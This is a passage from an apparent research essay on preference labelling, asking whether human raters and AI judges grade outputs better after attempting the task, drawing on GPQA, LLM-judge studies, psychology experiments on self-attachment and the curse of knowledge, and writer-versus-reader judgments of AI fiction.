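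Conceding can also be a mistake. On a question about quantum noise, the first expert apologised for a careless error and said they liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that the wording was wrong, because the question used a mathematical description of a process acting on a quantum state as if it described the state itself. The question also contained an incorrect formula. According to the post, a physicist could still identify the intended option, but the first expert had taken the blame on a faulty question. Attempting a task may therefore also help raters discover that the prompt is broken, which a choice between two outputs would not reveal.

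The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. This rule can still let bad questions through, because an expert may pick the question writer's answer for a different and wrong reason, or because the expert shares the writer's misconception. The post's author guesses that such false agreement is rare but has no measurement of it, and the only check he can think of is to have writers and experts discuss every question.

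A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that language models had more or less saturated GPQA by the winter of 2025, meaning that their scores had come close to the highest the test could usefully measure. Raters can only be given a pair with one right and one wrong output on questions that the models sometimes miss. As models improve, those questions will tend to be the harder ones, and experts will probably answer them correctly less often than they do the test's questions as a whole.

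### AI judges that answer before scoring

Researchers can have an AI judge answer thousands of questions, which would be expensive with people, and then check whether it grades other answers better on the questions it got right. An early study of this kind, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), tested models from 2023 on 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 scored 79% for answering and 62% for grading. Google's PaLM-2 was the exception, scoring 66% for answering and 70% for grading.

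Knowing the answer did not guarantee a correct grade. On questions that the judges had answered correctly, they graded 80–90% of other models' answers correctly, although perfect use of what they knew would have given 100%. GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct. When a judge had answered incorrectly and another model correctly, the judge still accepted 73–89% of the correct answers. This could mean that judges recognised correct answers, or that they tended to accept any answer.

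Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found signs of the second explanation in 11 newer models. All of them marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A judge that does this looks accurate when the answers are good, regardless of its ability. After controlling for whether the answer being graded was correct, the researchers found only a weak link between how well a model solved a given question and how well it graded an answer to that question. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset reported in detail.

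These measurements concern ability, because the judges did not have their earlier answers in front of them. They were more like a rater who could do the task than one who had just done it. Lin's team then gave each judge its own answer as a reference, and the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. Some of that rise is almost automatic, since if a judge relies on its own answer, its judgments will tend to be right or wrong along with that answer. The effect on accuracy is more informative. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, judging with the model's own answer beat ordinary judging once the model could solve more than half of the questions. The researchers expect this cut-off to vary between datasets. The cut-off is close to the 0.53 calculated earlier only by coincidence, since b and m in that example were invented, but the formula does predict this pattern.

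*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest parallel to preference labels. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and asked AI judges to pick the correct answer in each pair. The judges had either no reference answer, their own answer, or one written by a person. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o and the experts.

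| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When given a correct answer, GPT-4o graded the questions it had missed almost as well as the others (last column). This suggests that the gap arose mostly because GPT-4o lacked the answer, and only in small part because those questions were harder to grade. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with a human answer than GPT-4o did without one.

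The other four judges showed much the same pattern on pairs of answers. Their own answers raised kappa on the questions they had solved but not on any they had missed. The drops on missed questions were mostly small compared with the margins of error, and results were mixed when the judges graded single answers. Across these studies, answering a question first helps an AI judge if its answer is right, but can make its judgments worse if its answer is wrong.

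For GPT-4o, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Its own answer raised kappa by 0.08 on questions it had solved and lowered it by 0.14 on questions it had missed. These effects would balance if it solved about 64% of the questions, and it solved 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others. This estimate is rough because kappas from separate groups of questions don't average exactly, but it suggests that even the most accurate of these models gained little overall from its own answers.

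In another test, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges human-written answers edited to contain a mistake. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.21 with the edited answers, and 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question. This fits the distinction between a wrong answer that matches the wrong output and one that matches neither. The judges could apparently disregard an unrelated reference, but a plausible, mistaken one led them to reject correct answers.

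Judges that can barely solve a task seem to be of little use as graders. The Claude Sonnet judge in *Competence, Not Accuracy* solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing would give 20%. When Chen and colleagues compared its scores for right and wrong answers to the same question, the right answer scored higher 49% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge solved 57% of the factual questions, and there the right answer scored higher 74% of the time.

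### From AI judges to people

These results make it more plausible that attempting a task helps capable raters and misleads weak ones, but people differ from AI judges in ways that could change how much attempts help or mislead them. For example, the judges that Oh and colleagues tested could reply "I don't know" but seldom did, even on questions they had been unable to answer. A person who has struggled with a question for five minutes usually has some idea that she failed, so she may give her own answer less weight.

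Human raters and AI judges may also differ in how often their errors match those of the model they grade. AI judges often learn from data similar to the model's, which makes shared errors more likely. A human rater's mistakes could overlap less with the model's, which would make the rater's failed attempt at the task less harmful, or they could overlap more if the model has picked up a popular misconception.

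People also remember things from attempting a task that aren't in their written answer. A programmer remembers the approach she abandoned and the case she was unsure about, and either might help her find a fault in an output even if her own function was wrong. Giving an AI judge a copy of its earlier answer tests little of this benefit. However, attempting the task takes a person more effort, and someone who has spent the morning solving problems may read the outputs less carefully in the afternoon.

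The ability to do a task and the ability to judge it may be more closely linked in people than in language models. Oh and colleagues note that human evaluators are generally assumed to understand a task and be able to do it, and they warn against assuming the same of a language model because it produces good answers. The assumption is also doubtful for many crowdworkers. GPQA measures roughly how often specialists' own answers are right, but not how well those specialists would have chosen between two outputs without first attempting the question, or how often their mistakes would have matched the wrong output. The experiment proposed earlier could measure both.

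## How an attempt can bias the rater

A rater who has written a median function may prefer the output that looks like hers, even when both outputs are correct. She may also misjudge how hard the task is for the person who will read the answer, or lose patience with an output that fails at something she has just managed. The calculation of when an attempt is worthwhile leaves out these tendencies, because it counts the rater's own answer only as evidence about which output is right. Psychologists have studied all three tendencies, though mostly in people judging other people's answers and behaviour rather than a language model's outputs.

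### Attachment to one's own answer

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people favour an argument because it is theirs by showing it to them as someone else's. On Mechanical Turk, 237 people solved five logic puzzles (syllogisms), choosing one of five answers to each and writing down their reasons. They then saw each puzzle again with their earlier answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answers. On one puzzle the researchers had swapped the two, so the answer labelled as the participant's own was one she had not given, and the argument attributed to someone else was hers.

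Of the participants, 47% didn't notice. Among these, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them. They rejected it more often when their original answer was invalid (66%) than when it was valid (41%), so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones when they thought someone else had written them. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures: 58% overall, 69% for invalid answers and 43% for valid ones.

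The second experiment also tested how critically people judge their own arguments while writing them. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. On the puzzle that the researchers later manipulated, only 23 of 164 people changed their answer after writing their argument. They abandoned valid answers about as often (13%) as invalid ones (17%), so writing out their reasons did little to help them notice mistakes.

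In the first experiment, the rise in valid answers from 41% to 62% among people who missed the swap overstates how much detachment helped. The researchers had attributed the valid answer to everyone who had been wrong and an invalid one to everyone who had been right, so choosing at random between the two would have raised the share to 50%. The difference between the 66% and 41% rejection rates is better evidence that people were judging the arguments on their merits.

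A rater who has solved a task herself may check outputs less carefully when they match her answer. Suppose she is comparing two functions that compute a median, and she has worked out that the median of 1, 2, 4, 10 is 3. If only one function returns 3, she may accept it without reading it closely and check the other line by line. If both return 3 but one crashes on an empty list, she may miss the crash because she agrees with both results. She could then pick the worse function even though her own answer was right.

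The experiments excluded everyone who reported noticing the swap, and people who had solved the puzzle noticed more often (64% against 41% in the first experiment). The results therefore come disproportionately from weaker solvers. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical reading that some of them paid little attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they missed the swap, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

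The same research group then tried the swap with numbers instead of arguments. In Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, saw each estimate again beside another person's, and could revise it. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

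Someone who first estimates 70, is advised that the answer is 80 and settles on 72 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. Averaging the two figures would give it a weight of 0.5. On the ordinary questions in the first experiment, the average weight was only 0.23. The advice was always correct, but participants didn't know that.

On one question, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as each participant's own estimate and the participant's real estimate as the advice. Participants who missed the swap gave their real estimate a weight of 0.39, so they leaned towards the arbitrary number. In the later experiments, the number presented as their own was their estimate for a different country.

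| Experiment | Missed the swap | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of advice, swapped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number shown as own | 76 of 99 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Own answers to two questions exchanged | 84 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Same, with one year subtracted from each number | 33 of 50 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Exchanged answers, with instructions to respond quickly | 37 of 50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

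Remembering the reasons for an answer doesn't seem to fully explain why people hold on to it. In the swapped questions, those reasons should have favoured the advice, which was people's own estimate, yet they gave it a weight well below 0.5 in every experiment. Inventing new reasons for the attributed number doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because people who had to respond quickly held on to that number just as much. In the second and third experiments, people whose estimates were further from the truth gave advice about as much weight as people whose estimates were close. A rater who has failed an item may therefore be as attached to her answer as one who has solved it.

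Familiarity seems to have a separate effect. In the first experiment, the supposed advice was a number the participant had entered minutes earlier, while the number labelled as hers was new to her. In the second experiment, both numbers were familiar, and the weight participants gave the advice dropped from 0.39 to 0.26. Trouche and colleagues suggest that repetition made the advice more convincing, as repeated statements tend to seem truer. A rater could therefore favour an output that uses her own method because the method is familiar, as well as because she is attached to it.

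They also cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel that comes closer to comparing an attempt with no attempt. People who couldn't form an opinion before seeing other people's opinions took them into account in a largely unbiased way. Still, a weight of about 0.2 probably exaggerates how stubborn raters would be. The advice in these experiments was a number from a stranger, with no explanation, and people discount advice less when the adviser is an expert or can argue for it. Most outputs contain some explanation. A rater also doesn't have to give up her own answer, because she is choosing between two others.

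Rodriguez and Oppenheimer (2025) found in *Side effects may include* that people rated their own written solutions higher than outsiders did. The researchers asked 181 people to propose solutions to five problems, such as how to stop thefts of office supplies, and to rate them from 1 to 5. Another 113 people then rated many of the same solutions. Solutions for motivating a teenager who had stopped doing homework received an average of 3.85 from the people who had proposed them and 3.14 from the outsiders. The average gap across the five problems was 0.58 points. Both groups then listed two good and two bad consequences of each solution and rated it again. Ratings fell in both groups, but the gap remained, at 0.64 points.

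The two groups were separate samples, not randomly assigned. The gap may also reflect taste more than attachment, since people tend to propose the kind of solution they like. For example, a programmer who writes terse functions may have already preferred them.

### Felt difficulty

Raters often have to judge how useful an answer will be to someone else, and a rater who has done the task can draw on how hard she found it. In a 1996 study by Kelley and Jacoby, people who solved an anagram could judge its difficulty for others from their own experience of solving it, while people who saw the solution had to find another basis.

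Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tested how answering a question first affects people's estimates of whether others know the answer. Their 352 students studied the answers to some of 40 trivia questions up to three times, then estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying. About half answered each question just before estimating, and the rest answered the questions after making all their estimates.

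The researchers measured how heavily the students' estimates relied on their own experience, meaning whether they could answer the question and how quickly. Reliance was 0.55 for those who answered first and 0.48 for those who answered afterwards, with a higher number meaning heavier reliance. Both groups relied on their own experience too heavily, since it predicted other people's knowledge with a strength of only about 0.35. But answering first didn't make the students worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. Their estimates correlated with the true difficulty at 0.48, against 0.47 for the others.

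Learning the answers distorted students' judgments of difficulty more. In another of their experiments, 131 students answered the same questions three times and saw the correct answer each time. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%. Their estimates of how many untrained students would know the answers rose from 53% to 57%, although the true figure was 44%. They also became slightly worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the questions, the overestimates grew only for that half. This is another reason to withhold feedback in the experiment proposed earlier. Experts seem to have a similar problem. According to Think Insights, Hinds (1999) found that they underestimated how many errors novices would make.

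How hard a rater found the task could affect their preference label when one output explains more than the other. Suppose two outputs contain the same correct median function, but one adds a paragraph about lists of even length. A rater who got stuck on such lists may value the paragraph, while one who wrote the function in a minute may see it as padding. The first rater will probably be the better guide if the user is a beginner, and the second if the user is a professional. Extending the findings from estimates to labels is a guess, however, because the students predicted what other people knew and did not choose between two explanations.

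### Harshness towards failure

Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren argue in *When Having ‘Been There’ Doesn’t Mean I Care* that having been through a difficult experience can make people less forgiving of others who struggle with it. They report that people who had endured a distressing event, such as bullying, judged another person's failure to endure a similar event more harshly than did people who had never experienced it or were still going through it.

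In one experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *I (Don't) Feel Your Pain*, researchers recruited people at a polar-bear plunge, where participants jump into freezing water. These people read about someone who had decided to take the plunge but backed out at the last minute, and then answered questions about how much compassion they felt. A plausible mechanism is the hot–cold empathy gap, in which a person who is now calm remembers getting through an experience but underestimates how distressing it was at the time.

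If the same thing happens with ordinary tasks, raters who solve an item may judge outputs more harshly than raters who fail it. For example, a programmer who has just got her function working may be less forgiving of a bug in an output than one who is still stuck. Keeping only raters who solved the item would then select for harshness as well as ability.

Past experience doesn't always make people harsher. According to a University of Florida summary of the research, people who had overcome a hardship were more compassionate than others towards those who were coping with it successfully. Gerace (2017), in *Does Past Experience Increase Empathy?*, writes that similar experiences can both help and hinder people's understanding of others.

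Harshness is the hardest of the biases considered here to apply to preference labels. Failing to write a median function is much less serious than being bullied, and raters may feel no compassion for a language model anyway. But they do form views about what a model can do, and those views can change their labels.

### Beliefs about the model's ability

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road. A rater who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the inland road, even if both recorded drives ended safely, because the car will learn from her label and may later fall off the cliff. In their model, the probability of preferring drive A to drive B is:

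P(A preferred to B) = σ(α(V(A) − V(B))).

Here V adds up how much each action in a drive improves on what the rater thinks the car would otherwise do, given how well she expects it to drive afterwards. The number α measures how consistently she follows that judgment. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but two raters who want the same thing can give opposite labels if they disagree about how well the car can drive.

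To test whether beliefs change labels, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one.

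The result isn't very secure. The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 46 in each group, mainly because many had failed the attention checks. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

They also simulated the effect of a wrong belief, using an agent that moved around a grid and lost points for falling off a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on the correct belief led to an average score of −7.36, and labels that assumed flawless movement led to −8.45. When it moved flawlessly, the correct belief led to 7.92, and assuming random movement half the time led to 3.47. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed flawless movement led to a higher score than labels based on the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47).

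Attempting an item could change a rater's beliefs in a similar way. After failing to restructure a large program, she may doubt that a model can do it reliably and prefer an output that makes a small, safe repair. Nobody in the driving study attempted the task as part of the experiment, so this link is untested. It is also more likely to matter when raters judge agents that act over many steps than when they judge a finished answer, such as a short function they can run. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations, which would make them rely less on guesses from their own experience.

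### Which biases survive a pairwise comparison

Some of these biases disappear when raters choose between two outputs, because only the gap between their scores affects the choice. Suppose a rater's judgments before any attempt correspond to scores of 1.2 for the correct median function and 0.4 for the faulty one. The table shows what happens if an attempt changes those scores.

| Effect of the attempt | Correct output | Faulty output | Gap | Chance of picking the correct output |
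|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| She marks both down by 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| She adds 0.5 to the faulty output for resembling her answer | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 57% |
| She adds 0.5 to the correct output for resembling her answer | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 79% |

If a rater is equally harsh on both outputs, the difference between their scores stays the same, as the second row shows. But if she favors the output that resembles her own attempt, the difference changes because she raises only that output's score.

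A rater's severity can also affect which response she prefers if it applies only to particular faults. Suppose the faulty function's friendly explanation adds 1.0 to its value for the rater and its error subtracts 0.8, with the two functions otherwise equal. She will choose it 55% of the time. If solving the problem makes her 50% more severe about errors, the error will subtract 1.2 and she will choose the faulty function 45% of the time. This added severity improves her label, but severity about something trivial, such as a variable name she had chosen carefully in her own function, would make it worse.

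The same distinction applies to how hard the task feels. A rater who decides that the task is hard and forgives both outputs equally will give the same label as before, but one who starts to value a longer explanation may give a different label. The driving study used only pairwise comparisons, so it shows directly that beliefs about ability can affect them.

Raters' preference for outputs similar to their own attempts is less likely to average out when those attempts have more in common. If half the raters wrote something like the correct function and half something like the faulty one, they would pick the correct output 68% of the time, almost the same as with no bias. If 80% wrote something like the faulty one, perhaps because they had learned from the same textbook, the figure would drop to 62%.

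The proposed experiment could separate attachment from taste by borrowing Tullis and Feder's change of order. Raters in the study arm would write their own answers after labelling instead of before. If they chose the output closer to their later answer 60% of the time, and raters in the attempt arm did so 70% of the time, the ten-point difference would estimate the bias from answering first. The estimate would probably be too low, because some raters in the study arm would copy ideas from the output they had just chosen.

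## Judges who practise the craft

A rater who writes fiction or performs gymnastics draws on that experience when judging every item, including those she has never attempted. Fiction offers the most detailed comparison, because trained writers and general readers judged the same pairs of texts. The two groups disagreed sharply about text from ordinary chatbots, but much less about text from a model trained on the books of the author it was imitating.

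### Writers and readers on the same pairs

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, researchers recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one further passage. They then wrote their own version of that further passage in the author's style, using up to 450 words. Three writers worked on each of 50 authors, producing 150 excerpts.

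Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompts. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's books, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

Judges saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without being told where either came from, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers and either 19 or 21 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

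| Judgment | Writers' odds ratio | Writers choosing AI | Readers' odds ratio | Readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writer. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because each divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. If judges pick the AI excerpt with probability p, then:

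odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that writers picked the AI 58% of the time, not 65%. The study reports the percentages for the fine-tuned model. The percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the formula and are approximate, because their odds ratios average over three models.

On quality, general readers leaned towards prompted AI and writers leaned against it, so a reward model trained on one group's labels would learn to reward what the other group marked down. Once the AI was fine-tuned, the writers also favoured it, though only modestly on quality. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio on quality runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% to 63% of choices. General readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for quality and p = 0.021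 for style).

The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did.

| Kappa within each group | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The writers' kappa of 0.67 shows that they could tell the fine-tuned AI's work from their colleagues', even though their 58% was close to an even split. With that kappa, two writers would choose the same excerpt about 84% of the time, so they mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won. By the same calculation, two general readers judging the quality of prompted AI would agree only about 55% of the time. The general readers' individual choices were hard to predict, but across 2,850 of them the overall preference for the AI is clear.

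People with similar training may share a taste as well as a skill, so high agreement among the writers doesn't make them right. Some of them raised this in interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper by two of the same researchers. One said that students arrive on these programmes having read "all the same books", and another compared the programmes' homogenising effect to that of AI.

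The companion paper used the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers, and decided each pair by majority vote. When the AI had only been prompted, the writers preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2%. General readers preferred the AI excerpt in 56.0% of pairs with prompting alone and 68.9% after fine-tuning. Because the writers were the same people, these results are not an independent replication.

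The larger study found a significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but the companion paper did not, most likely because its sample was small. The companion paper compares 90 majority votes from each group, so its 6.7-point difference in quality has a margin of error of about 14 points. A comparison of that size could easily miss a real gap of 12 points, like the one in the larger study.

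### The reasons they gave

Both groups had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers most often praised writing that flowed well, was clearly organised or was easy to follow. They also called excerpts moving or beautiful, usually without saying what in the text made them so. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, were "unbearably long". That is a fair objection if the question is about general quality, but as a judgment of style it would penalise the excerpt for imitating Wallace accurately.

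The writers' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted particular lines. The writers discussed the narrator's point of view, what a detail revealed about a character, and whether the text explained things it should have left unsaid. In one imitation of Annie Ernaux, the narrator watches a wealthier girl eat yogurt and remarks that she didn't know what yogurt was. Writers liked this because it conveyed the difference in class indirectly. In the competing excerpt, the narrator states that her working-class origins showed in her face and behaviour, which one writer found condescending.

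Writers and general readers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. A fine-tuned model's imitation of Tony Tulathimutte was full of internet slang and long, digressive sentences. A writer praised its idiosyncratic voice, while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the plainer human version. If the prompt had asked for a clear summary, the general reader's label might have been more useful.

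### Why fine-tuning changed the writers' preference

The companion paper's results for GPT-4o alone are the cleanest comparison, because the larger study's prompted condition also includes two other models. Writers preferred GPT-4o 12% of the time when it was only prompted, and about five times as often after fine-tuning. General readers' preference for GPT-4o did not change significantly. Fine-tuning seems to have removed something that the writers disliked and general readers hadn't minded.

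Clichés are the most obvious possible explanation for the writers' choices. The researchers had another AI model list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers independently checked the list and kept only phrases that both accepted. The researchers also scored every excerpt with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Writers were much less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if it had a higher Pangram score.

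That last result mostly repeats the finding that the writers preferred human work, and it doesn't show which features they were responding to. Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so its score is almost equivalent to the excerpt's origin. The estimated penalty for quality, −2.01 on the logarithmic scale, is practically the logarithm of the writers' odds ratio (log 0.13 = −2.04).

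For prompted AI, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices, and the three measured features together accounted for 25.4%. Most of the writers' dislike must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the over-explanation and lack of a distinct voice that they complained about. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. Pangram flagged so few fine-tuned excerpts that there was hardly any link left to explain, so this result doesn't mean that writers had stopped minding clichés.

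The writers' judgments of quality and style were also less closely correlated with fine-tuned AI (0.39) than with prompted AI (0.64). Among general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. The researchers suggest that signs of AI had been lowering the writers' opinion of both quality and style at once, and that without those signs the writers could judge each separately.

One possible explanation is that the writers applied the same standard throughout and responded to better text. Another is that they marked down the prompted excerpts because they recognised them as AI, then lost the ability to recognise AI text. The detailed faults they cited support the first explanation, although people can find reasons for a choice after making it. The interviews partly support the second, since several of the writers had believed they could recognise AI text, and one said that "you want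 to always be picking the person". Showing writers identical excerpts with randomly assigned labels of origin would measure how much suspicion affects their choices. Removing only the clichés from some excerpts would test the first explanation.

What a reward model learns from writers' labels depends on why they penalise a text. If they penalise over-explanation, the model can learn to reward restraint, which would be useful in other kinds of writing. If they penalise whatever sounds like a chatbot, the model may learn to reward text that is hard to recognise as machine-written, and the labels will become less informative as soon as the chatbot's habits change.

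Some writers also had doubts about their own criteria. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them a few weeks after the judging and showed them pairs in which they or another judge had preferred the AI text. One said they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more original one. Readability was also the criterion general readers used most, so writers' training may add other criteria without displacing it.

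The comparison was also uneven. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as the prompts, while the human writers had only 20 sample passages by an author they may not have known well. Imitating someone else's voice may also not be what they do best. The reversal shows that trained writers can prefer AI text in a blind comparison of short imitations, but not that they would prefer it to their colleagues' original stories.

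### Profiles of readers

Some earlier studies of AI fiction found that readers preferred AI stories, while others found that critics strongly rejected them. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that much of this apparent conflict comes from differences between readers. They reanalysed five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 people.

The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the emotional tone changed. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model on pairs of stories the reader had rated differently, to predict the higher-rated story from the differences in those features. They then grouped readers by how much each feature contributed to their model's predictions, without using information about who was an expert.

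The readers fell into two groups. In the first, mainly lay readers, predictions of preferences relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. In the second, mainly critics and professional writers, they relied more on variety of topics, rhythm and changes in sentiment. A feature's importance does not show whether readers prefer more or less of it, so the researchers also compared the stories each group tended to favour. The stories experts favoured had a less cheerful tone on average and looser connections between neighbouring sentences, so these readers might well give lower scores to text that is easier to follow.

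These profiles match the reasons that the two groups gave in the imitation study. They also help explain the reversal, since Marco and colleagues conclude that a group of readers favours AI stories more when the stories have features that the group values. However, experts and lay readers judged different stories, so the evidence that expertise causes the difference is weaker than the neat division suggests. The table covers the four datasets for which Marco and colleagues map the stories and readers' preferences.

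| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | How often readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Patricio Pron, an established novelist | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

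Further down the table, the readers are more expert and the human writing they judged is also stronger, so either could explain the difference in their preferences. Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories, and critics might have preferred the small model's film synopses to those of average writers. The profiles have the same problem. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories she read, so readers of one dataset may be grouped together partly because they read the same stories.

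The literature students are an exception. They all judged stories from one dataset but fell into both groups, so the choice of stories cannot be the whole explanation, although there were only ten of these students. Marco and colleagues stress that their data show associations, and that establishing causes would take experiments that change one feature at a time. The imitation study gave both groups identical pairs, which separates the effect of the readers from that of the texts, but it does not show which part of the writers' background mattered.

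### Which kind of experience?

The 28 writers had at least three of the four kinds of experience described earlier. They had studied writing, which gave them domain expertise, and nearly all had published fiction, which shows task practice. They had also taught undergraduate writing classes, so they were used to judging other people's prose. They were paid per judgment, $7.50 for quality and $10 for style, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour.

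Some writers may also have judged pairs from prompts they had attempted themselves. A writer who had imitated Han Kang could not judge the pair containing her own excerpt, but that rule alone would not stop her from judging the pairs containing the other two writers' versions. Each writer produced just over five excerpts on average, and two other writers worked on each of those prompts, so about 11 of the roughly 145 pairs a writer could judge would have come from prompts she had attempted.

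If the researchers otherwise assigned pairs at random, the writers would have attempted the item themselves for only about 7% of the labels they gave. Even if those attempts completely determined the labels, they could have moved the writers' overall rate by at most about seven points. Writers and general readers differed by about 31 points on the quality of prompted AI, so at least three quarters of that gap must come from the writers' training, practice and other differences between the groups.

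The researchers have published anonymised data on individual judgments, which could still show whether attempting a prompt affects how a writer judges excerpts written for it. If the records can be linked to the people who wrote the excerpts, one could take pairs judged by both a writer who had attempted the prompt and a writer who had not, and compare their choices. This would hold training roughly constant, but it would not be a randomised test, because the writers chose which authors to imitate and probably chose ones they liked.

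### Judges who can perform the skill

Sport makes it easier to separate experience of performing a skill from experience of judging it, because a person can be a licensed judge without being able to perform the skill. Judges' scores can also be compared with a reference score based on the rules, while no such standard exists for deciding which of two literary excerpts is better.

Pizzera (2012), in *Gymnastic Judges Benefit From Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts*, showed 58 judges videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves scored it more accurately than those who could not. Because all the participants were judges, this is better evidence that being able to perform a skill helps in judging it than a comparison between judges and the public would be. But Pizzera did not randomly assign judges to learn the skill, so those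 who could perform it may have spent longer in the sport or been better observers to begin with.

Pizzera and colleagues' later eye-tracking study of 35 judges weakens the case. Judges who could perform the vault looked at different parts of the gymnast's body from those who could not, but their scores were not measurably more accurate. Judges with higher licence levels did score more accurately, which points to rating experience or training in the rules. However, the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit from being able to perform the vault. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

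The difference in gaze is relevant to preference labels even without a difference in accuracy. Someone who has written many median functions may go straight to the line that handles lists of even length, while an experienced rater who doesn't program may check whether the output follows the instructions. The two could be right equally often but make different mistakes, in which case combining their labels would help more than collecting more labels from either one.

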